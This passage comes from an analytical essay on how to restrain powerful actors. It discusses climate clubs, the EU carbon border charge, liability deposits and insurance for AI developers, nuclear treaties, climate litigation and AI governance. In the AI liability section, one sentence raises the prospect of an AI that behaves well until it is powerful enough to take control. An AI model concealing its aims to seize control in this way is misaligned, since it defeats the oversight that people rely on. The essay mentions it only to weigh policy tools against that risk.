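|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| **Total without a tariff** | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| Effect of a 4% tariff | 36.7 | −15.6 |
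| **Total with the tariff** | 35.5 | −8.6 |

The United States is $8.2 billion better off staying out if non-members face no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off joining if they do. Most of the gain from joining comes from taxing imports from non-members, so it would disappear if every country joined. The penalty for leaving would remain, though. If all other countries were members, even a 2 per cent tariff would cost the United States about $10 billion, more than the $8.2 billion it would save by leaving.

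Nordhaus then simulated 15 countries and regions with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. None joined without a tariff.

| Carbon price | Cut in emissions if all join | How many of the 15 join |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All, with a tariff of 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | Nine at 1%, all at 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | About three at 2%, thirteen at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | About four at 9%, and not all even at 10% |

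The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of joining rises much faster than the carbon price, while the tariff hurts outsiders no more than it does at lower prices. In the simplest version of the model, costs rise with the square of the emissions cut, so four times the price means 16 times the cost. The club is therefore weakest at the deep cuts that governments now say they need. It might do better today than in the model, because the model uses cost estimates from 2009, before most of the fall in solar and battery prices.

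The model also assumes that nobody retaliates. If outsiders responded with tariffs, club members could lose much of their gains, such as the $36.7 billion shown above. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid WTO members to single out particular countries for higher tariffs, so Nordhaus wanted governments to amend trade law to permit the club's tariffs and ban retaliation. But a country that expects to be a target has little reason to agree to that. Nordhaus warned that governments should accept the danger to open trade only if the climate benefits are clearly worth it.

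The burden would also fall unevenly. The European Union joined in 83 per cent of the simulations with a tariff, India in 53 per cent and South Africa in 45 per cent. South Africa often loses either way, because its economy is so carbon-intensive that both cutting emissions and paying the tariff are expensive. Nordhaus would exempt poor countries until they reach middle income, but India and South Africa already have.

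Payments could compensate countries for restraint, as they did under the Montreal Protocol, but Nordhaus left them out of his climate club proposal because they can make a club unstable. If three regions share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and two regions can undo any other division in the same way. The Montreal fund avoided much of this problem by paying agreed compliance costs instead of dividing the whole gain.

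### Europe's carbon charge at the border

The closest existing policy to a climate club is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), whose full phase began on 1 January 2026. It covers goods such as steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser. The European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* describes it as a tool against carbon leakage, which happens when production moves to countries with weaker climate rules.

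Importers must buy certificates at about the price that European producers pay for emission permits. If that price is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide and making a tonne of steel emitted two tonnes, the full charge is €160. If the steelmaker has already paid €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the importer can deduct €40, under a rule set out in the European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism*. This gives a foreign government some reason to price carbon itself, because it can then collect money that would otherwise go to Europe.

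No importer has bought a certificate yet because, as Jones Day's *The CBAM definitive phase between regulatory ambition and political hesitation* (2026) explains, sales open on 1 February 2027. Importers must hand in their first certificates, for goods imported in 2026, by 30 September 2027, according to ICAP, a partnership of governments with carbon markets. The charge will start far below its full level because it rises only as European producers lose their free permits, and they lose 2.5 per cent a year in 2026 and 2027.

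The effects so far are therefore mostly on expectations and politics. *UK and EU carbon border rules reshape steel trade flows* (Silva, 2026) reports that an adviser at the accounting firm EY believes the British and European charges are already changing steel trade, but this is one person's impression, not a measurement. Britain and the EU have agreed to link their carbon markets and exempt each other's steel from the charges, which is how a club is supposed to attract members. However, *UK Steel urges government to reverse early CBAM exemption for EU steel* (Haas, 2026) reports that British steelmakers object to exempting European steel a year before the EU exempts theirs.

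On 1 December, EU negotiators provisionally agreed that from 2028 the charge would also cover 417 products made largely of steel or aluminium (Silva, 2026, *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause*). The deal still needs formal adoption and includes an emergency brake for price spikes (Silva, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*).

Other countries are resisting:

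- **Russia:** the WTO set up a panel on 25 September to hear its complaint, as Garg (2026), in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*, reports. The EU had blocked the first request in July.
- **United States:** it opened an investigation in October and calls the charge discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US probes EU carbon border tax over potential trade barriers* (2026).
- **India:** its small steel exporters face new paperwork, extra costs and weaker European demand, according to Das (2026), in *EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*.

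This resistance came before anyone had paid the charge, and a uniform tariff on all goods would probably provoke much more. The EU has chosen a penalty that is easier to defend legally, but if Nordhaus is right, it is too narrow to persuade many countries to join a club.

### Making AI developers liable

Liability means that whoever causes harm has to pay for it. It works badly when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, and lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, so it expects to pay only $5 billion. Liability alone gives it no reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster.

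In Tan's race model, a shared disaster does not deter a developer that expects to suffer it anyway when its rival deploys. A liability that only the deployer pays does deter it. Let *L* be that liability, *I* the cost of deploying and π the chance that the AI is safe. If the winner takes everything, the developer deploys once the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*L*)/π. With the earlier figures, where deploying costs 8, the AI is safe with a probability of 80 per cent and a disaster costs each rival 100, this gives:

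| Liability | Prize at which a developer deploys |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 50 | 22.5 |
| 100 | 35 |
| 200 | 60 |

The two rivals together would also start to gain from deployment at a prize of 60. Tan therefore concludes that the liability must be at least twice the loss to each rival, because it has to account for the losses of both. If bystanders would lose another 800, the minimum liability rises to 1,000 by the same reasoning.

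If a disaster ended civilisation, no court could award damages and nobody could collect them. Tan therefore proposes that developers place a deposit with an independent custodian before deploying. They would forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed.

Tan admits that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe. But in his formula, the developer pays only if its AI turns out to be unsafe. If the developer is certain to forfeit the deposit for deploying without a certificate, a deposit of 40 raises the threshold to 60, as a liability of 200 does. However, a developer with a certificate for an unsafe system would keep its deposit, and nobody yet knows how to certify that a very capable AI is safe.

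Tan expects liability to work best for severe but survivable accidents. He argues that it would also make extinction less likely, because these accidents and extinction would come from the same failures of alignment. This argument is plausible for ordinary carelessness but less convincing for an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take control, because such an AI might not cause smaller accidents first.

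### Sharing the winner's gains

Even a large liability may not deter a developer that expects to lose everything if its rival wins. Tan's other remedy is to promise the loser a share of the prize. If each rival would lose *D* in a disaster, the share must be at least (1 − π)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*) to remove the incentive to deploy too early. In the example this is 20/48, or about 42 per cent. If each rival would lose 1,000, the minimum share rises to 49 per cent.

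An equal split removes any gain from going first, so even a safe AI might arrive late. Tan considers delay the better mistake because people can recover from it, but perhaps not from an unsafe deployment.

One way to share the gains is a windfall clause, an advance commitment to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Companies can also own shares in their rivals, as Google does in Anthropic. But both arrangements divide money, and a government may be racing for military power, which is much harder to divide. A winner strong enough to dominate the world could also break its promise to share. Sharing the gains therefore looks most useful among companies under the same legal system and least useful between the United States and China.

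### When does insurance make companies safer?

Insurance can make companies more careless, since someone else pays for their accidents, but it can also make them safer if the insurer inspects them, charges risky companies more or refuses to cover them. Trout (2025) reviewed cases of both kinds in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* to work out when the benefits outweigh the carelessness.

He first asks whether companies are taking too little care in a way that insurers could correct, for example because they lack the assets to pay for the harm they might cause, are overconfident or face pressure from competitors. He then asks whether insurers would correct it, which depends on the type of risk, the customers and the structure of the insurance market. Insurers competing for business have sometimes charged too little or checked customers' precautions only superficially.

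Trout finds that insurance helps most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers. Customers already punish companies for faulty products by going elsewhere, but companies face little market penalty for harming strangers.

Frontier AI fits this description, but Trout does not expect suitable insurance to appear unless governments require it. He recommends a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophic risks and only a few major developers. The insurer would ideally be a mutual, which the insured companies own together, and no company could simply insure itself through its own subsidiary. If five developers shared losses equally, a $100 billion accident at one would cost each of them $20 billion, so the other four would have good reason to check on it. They would also be its competitors, which might make it reluctant to let them look. (Trout works for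 a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the research.)

Insurance for American nuclear power stations is a partial precedent. Under a rule in force since 1975, if an accident at one station costs more than its own insurance covers, the owners of all the others must contribute. But the law caps the owners' total liability, which leaves the public exposed to the cost of the worst accidents. Insurance for AI would have the same gap, because no insurer would pay out after human extinction and none would charge for the risk of it.

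A country's insurance requirement could cover foreign developers if the government made insurance a condition of selling AI there, much as the Montreal Protocol made membership a condition of trading CFCs. It would not cover foreign developers that sell nothing in the country, or secret military projects.

### Why these tools have little grip on nuclear arsenals

A government considering a nuclear first strike already faces a penalty far larger than any fine. Tan contrasts this with the AI race, where the loss from a disaster cancels out of the decision. A nuclear-armed state that waits can expect to survive, so the loss from war still counts against attacking. Suppose a first strike brings a loss of 8 and has a 10 per cent chance of disarming the enemy. If failure adds a loss of 100, the prize must exceed 980 to justify attacking, and if failure adds 1,000, it must exceed 9,080. In the AI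 race, the threshold was 10 in both cases.

The danger of accidents and escalation remains, and outsiders can offer or threaten little that would make nuclear states give up their weapons. No court can compel the United States, Russia or China to pay for the risk they impose, and no insurer could cover a nuclear war. Trade penalties are also weak, because these governments see their arsenals as protection against destruction. Russia kept fighting in Ukraine despite the sweeping sanctions Western countries imposed after its 2022 invasion, even though far less than its survival was at stake.

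Rewards have worked when a state had already decided to cut its nuclear arsenal. Between 1993 and 2013 the United States bought 500 tonnes of uranium from dismantled Russian weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and used it as fuel in power stations.

Penalties and rewards also work better on countries that do not yet have nuclear weapons. The main suppliers of civilian nuclear technology generally sell it only to countries that accept inspections, a condition that resembles the Montreal trade rule. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for reactor fuel, financial help and assurances about its borders. Russia, which had signed those assurances, invaded in 2014 and again in 2022, so governments that receive similar offers in future have good reason to doubt them.

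## Can states and citizens outside the few constrain them?

Countries outside the small group of powerful actors have been better at restraining each other than at restraining that group. Almost all countries have stayed without nuclear weapons, but none of the nine that have them has disarmed because others asked it to. Outsiders do better when a powerful government or company needs something from them, such as customers or military bases, or has to obey a court where they can bring a case.

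### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the only five members allowed to have the weapons (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise in Article VI to pursue disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

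The promise not to acquire nuclear weapons has held up well. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), a commentary from a British think tank, calls the record impressive by historical standards. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American protection also persuaded allies such as Japan and West Germany that they didn't need their own nuclear weapons.

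The promise to disarm has fared much worse. Members review the treaty about every five years, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The immediate dispute was about Iran, whose nuclear sites the United States and Israel had attacked. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a line saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, while Iran objected to it and wanted the attacks condemned.

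By then the draft contained little about disarmament anyway. The five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, had worked together to remove specific commitments, and the text had shrunk from 13 pages to eight. The deleted passages included a call for a successor to New START, criticism of growing arsenals, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Other members did save a passage that the United States had tried to delete, which urged the nuclear powers to ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests. But on most points five governments with a shared interest prevailed over more than 180 others, which is consistent with Olson's argument.

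Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said after the conference that the nuclear powers were wrong to assume that others would keep their side of the bargain regardless. So far, though, the assumption has been correct. The strongest threat a non-nuclear country could make is to leave the treaty and build a bomb, but it benefits from the treaty mainly because its neighbours have no bomb either. If Brazil left in protest at American warheads, Argentina might follow, which would make Brazil less safe and have little effect on the United States. Members once had more collective bargaining power because the original treaty ran for only 25 years and they could refuse to renew it. They gave up that option in 1995, when they extended the treaty for ever in return for further promises.

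The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* concludes that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. That is a fair description of recent years. The United States and Russia made enormous cuts to their arsenals around the end of the Cold War, but they did so because their relations had changed, and pressure from other NPT members probably played only a small part.

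### A ban that no nuclear-armed state has joined

Frustration with the NPT led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. From about 2010, campaigners and sympathetic governments tried to shift the discussion from deterrence to what the weapons do to people, and held three conferences on this in Norway, Mexico and Austria. On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted for the treaty, and only the Netherlands voted against. It came into force in January 2021 and forbids members to develop, test, own, host, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026) reports 75 parties and 26 further signatories, together slightly more than half of the world's countries.

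*The potential stigmatizing effect* (Sauer and Reveraert, 2018) explains that the ban's supporters aim to make owning nuclear weapons shameful. They never expected the ban to remove the weapons directly. If owning them became shameful, a government that wants to be respected would have to defend its arsenal to its own citizens and might eventually give it up. But stigma works only on those who share the standard they are breaking, and nuclear-armed governments tend to see their weapons as a source of prestige.

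Sauer and Reveraert describe several ways governments already deflect the stigma. Israel avoids the subject by neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they would never join the treaty. Nuclear-armed states also claim a higher purpose, such as keeping the peace, or blame other countries, as India blames China and Pakistan, and Pakistan blames India.

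The treaty's first review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, showed that its members could agree among themselves but had limited influence over nuclear-armed states. Members adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. The declaration called nuclear deterrence a "fallacy", Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). No nuclear-armed state attended, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026).

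Snyder (2026) argues in *After Five Years, What Impact Has the Nuclear Ban Treaty Had* that the treaty is working. Snyder, who works for the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, points out that treaty members condemned all nuclear threats in 2022 and that the G20, which includes several nuclear-armed states, called such threats "inadmissible" later that year. Banks, pension funds and other institutions with at least $4.7 trillion in combined assets also refuse to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons.

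Neither result is strong evidence of restraint. Russia's threats over Ukraine had alarmed governments regardless of the treaty, and in 2024 Russia lowered its stated threshold for using nuclear weapons. Arms companies can find other investors, and their main customers are governments that pay with tax money. The treaty also has not prevented the number of usable warheads from rising. That number reached its lowest point, 9,272, in the year of the vote and has since increased by 473, or about 5 per cent, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

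Governments can also weaken support for the treaty at home. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) reports a survey experiment in which Americans became more opposed to the ban after reading official criticism of it, especially criticism about security. The criticism hardly changed their existing dislike of nuclear weapons. So people can want the weapons gone eventually and still side with their government against a ban now.

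The campaigners' model was the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which influenced even some countries that stayed out. The United States never joined, yet it hardly used such mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they decided they might need mines. Stigma therefore seems to work best against weapons that governments think they can do without, and nuclear-armed governments believe they need theirs.

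NATO argues that the ban cannot reduce arsenals because no nuclear-armed state has joined it. This is right about the treaty's direct effect, but it could still matter for the 33 countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons, 29 of which are in Europe. If Belgium or Germany joined, it would have to remove the American bombs on its territory. However, public pressure to join works mainly in democracies. A campaign that succeeded only in western Europe would remove about a hundred American bombs and no Russian ones, so even sympathetic governments there have a reason to hesitate.

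### Climate cases and a fossil fuel treaty

Small island states have almost no influence over global emissions, so they have turned to courts. A group of Pacific law students began campaigning in 2019 for an opinion from the International Court of Justice, Vanuatu took up the idea, and in 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the court what the law requires. On 23 July 2025 the judges answered unanimously that all states, including those outside the climate treaties, have a duty to take care to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state may break the law by licensing or subsidising fossil fuel production, and it may then owe compensation to those it harms.

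The opinion weakens a common excuse for free riding, that a government bears no legal responsibility because many others contributed to the same damage. But the opinion is not binding, and one country can sue another before the court only if both accept its jurisdiction, which the United States and China generally do not. In early 2026, Vanuatu proposed a General Assembly resolution to follow up on the opinion, and the United States urged other governments to oppose it. More than a year after the opinion, countries' pledges for 2035 still came to at most a third of the emissions cuts that UNEP, in its October 2026 report, says are needed to keep peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C.

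National courts have produced clearer results, because governments usually obey their own judges. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The country narrowly met the target, partly because the pandemic reduced emissions. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden until after 2030, when it would restrict the freedom of younger generations. Within months, parliament raised its 2030 target from a 55 to a 65 per cent cut.

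Cases against companies have been harder to win. A Dutch court ordered Shell in 2021 to cut the emissions from its operations and products by 45 per cent by 2030, but an appeal court overturned the order in 2024. The appeal judges agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but refused to set a percentage, partly because another company could sell any fuel that Shell stopped reselling. The same replacement problem makes it hard to say how much carbon dioxide one producer controls.

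In Germany, the Peruvian farmer Saúl Luciano Lliuya sued the energy company RWE over the risk that a melting glacier would flood his home. He asked RWE to pay about 0.5 per cent of the cost of flood protection, matching its estimated share of historical emissions. The court dismissed the claim in 2025 because the risk to his house was too small, but accepted that large emitters could in principle be liable for damage abroad.

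If such cases start to succeed, they could work like a carbon tax, though probably a low one at first. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage and victims recover 1 per cent of that in court, the company pays $2 a tonne, which would change few investment decisions. Lawsuits may have more effect by forcing companies to disclose documents or by making lenders nervous.

The proposed Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty is modelled on the NPT in name and structure. Members would stop opening new coal, oil and gas projects, phase out existing ones and help poorer producers to develop other industries. Eighteen countries supported negotiations by late 2025. Most were small island states, but they also included Colombia, which exports a lot of coal and oil and joined the Netherlands in organising a conference on phasing out fossil fuels in April 2026. None of the largest producers supports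 the treaty. If only small producers cut output, their rivals would probably replace much of it, so for now the treaty is useful because it keeps countries discussing limits on production, which larger countries remove from UN texts.

### Market access and middle powers in AI

Outsiders have few treaties or court rulings to use against AI developers, but they can restrict access to their markets. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year, including 20 from the European Union. It will accept a European rule that costs it 2, such as a safety test, and may follow the rule everywhere to avoid running two versions of its product. Scholars call this spread of European rules the Brussels Effect. But if the rule were a pause that cost 40, the developer would rather leave Europe and lose the 20. A coalition that provided 50 of its revenue could impose the pause, but each member would be tempted to leave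 the coalition to attract the developer's data centres and get its newest models.

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue. But the Act deals mainly with products on the market. It does little to constrain a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratory, perhaps to design the next model, and it exempts military systems.

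In a separate assessment of AI governance, Chatham House finds that the Brussels Effect has yet to appear in AI. Many countries that might have copied the EU have chosen lighter rules or closer ties with the United States or China. Most large developers have accepted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but the code is voluntary. Companies also far outspend regulators. The EU set aside about €1 billion to enforce and implement the Act, while forecasters expected the largest cloud companies to invest $527 billion in 2026 alone.

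Middle powers, countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China, could in theory use the chip supply chain instead. At American urging, the Netherlands has stopped ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. But ASML depends on American components, so the Dutch would find it much harder to do the same to the United States. Chatham House thinks middle powers have become less keen on strict rules because they fear losing access to the best AI. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to work together on AI, among other things, but mainly to depend less on great powers and giant cloud companies. A coalition formed for that purpose might want more AI development of its own.

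Britain is trying to bring the United States and China into the same agreement. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency. Both countries belong to the G20, so the compact avoids the ban treaty's main weakness. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its declarations, and either country could insist on wording too vague to change anything. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has also indicated that a British AI law should wait for international principles, so Britain is asking others for commitments it has not yet written into its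 own law.

The UN has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel could help governments agree on the facts, as the UN's climate panel has done for warming, which would be useful where rivals disagree about the danger. But it can't force companies to show it their unreleased models. Chatham House warns that the UN's search for consensus tends to produce agreements no stronger than the least willing member will accept.

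Chatham House also argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its AI companies. This now looks too strong, since the heads of four of those companies have called for slower development. Chatham House's forecast that lasting rules will come only after a crisis is more persuasive. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on policy for AI or biotechnology, and several also thought that governments would act only after a disaster. The sample was small and chosen partly through personal contacts, so the study can't show how common that view is. If the view is right, outsiders can still draft rules and train inspectors now, so that both are ready when a crisis makes governments willing to act.

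### Citizens' assemblies and people not yet born

Some reformers would rather change who makes the decisions. In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen people hear from experts, discuss a question over several days or weekends, and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly on its abortion ban recommended legalisation, the government called a referendum, and 66 per cent of voters agreed in 2018. An assembly can therefore help settle a question that politicians have avoided, though in this case no powerful industry stood to lose money.

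A French assembly on climate change had less success. Its 150 members made 149 proposals in 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three, and his government and parliament weakened or dropped many others. French citizens had no way to hold the government to Macron's promise.

The problem is greater globally. A Global Assembly of 100 people, chosen by lottery to reflect the world's population, met online in 2021. With seats in proportion to population, a body of that size has about 18 members from China and four from the United States. The assembly presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference, but negotiators had no duty to respond to it.

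Several countries have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations. Nathan and Hyams describe these commissioners as a way to correct the human tendency to neglect unlikely disasters. Wales has had one since 2016. The commissioner can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but cannot overrule them. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway that the commissioner had criticised, though it also cited the cost.

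Stronger offices have been less secure. Israel's commissioner could ask for time to examine bills before parliament voted, and parliament let the office lapse after one five-year term. Hungary's commissioner could challenge harmful projects until a new constitution reduced the post to deputy ombudsman. These are only two cases, but a government has a motive to abolish an office that obstructs it, and future people cannot vote to keep it. A court that enforces constitutional rights, as in Germany, is harder to remove. But each of these bodies can constrain only its own country, and in Hauser and colleagues' experiment, voting reliably protected later groups only when it bound everyone.

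### Ostrom's many centres of authority

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom doubted that people need a single powerful authority to solve collective-action problems. She studied communities that had shared fisheries, forests and water for generations without ruining them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check this by looking at each other's hay. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements usually had clear membership, rules made by the users themselves, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated offences.

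In 2009 she applied this thinking to climate change. She argued that waiting for a global treaty would waste years in which cities, regions and countries could act. Many of their measures also bring local benefits, such as cleaner air or lower energy bills, and others can copy the measures that work. She called such a system of overlapping authorities polycentric.

United States federal law lets California set stricter car emission limits than the rest of the country and lets other states copy them. More than a dozen have, which means carmakers must sell cleaner cars in a large part of the American market. But local authorities can act without the national government only as long as it allows them to. In 2025 Congress revoked permission for California's plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035.

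The approach works better for emissions, where partial efforts add up, than for AI or nuclear weapons. If half of the world's regions ban a dangerous AI system, someone can still build it in the other half. Declaring a city free of nuclear weapons does not make it any safer from a nuclear missile.

Having many authorities does not guarantee that they cover the main dangers. Rhodes and Kemp mapped the treaties and organisations that deal with catastrophic risks and found overlapping mandates, large gaps and no central body with the power to coordinate a response. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the opposite position from Ostrom, arguing that unknown dangers from new technology are a strong reason for a world government and unprecedented surveillance. Such a government would remove the gaps, but nobody outside it could restrain it. Ostrom's approach avoids this danger but leaves some places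 without effective rules.

American states are now trying to constrain AI developers. In 2025 California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Such a fine is tiny for a company that spends billions on computing power, but employees, journalists and other states can hold the company to its published plans. Donald Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI, so these laws may not last.

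Several of the people Nathan and Hyams interviewed saw the most promise in action outside government, for instance by researchers and companies. Without waiting for a treaty, cloud providers could refuse to rent chips to a developer that skipped safety tests. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon, the providers best placed to refuse, also build AI models or own shares in companies that do.
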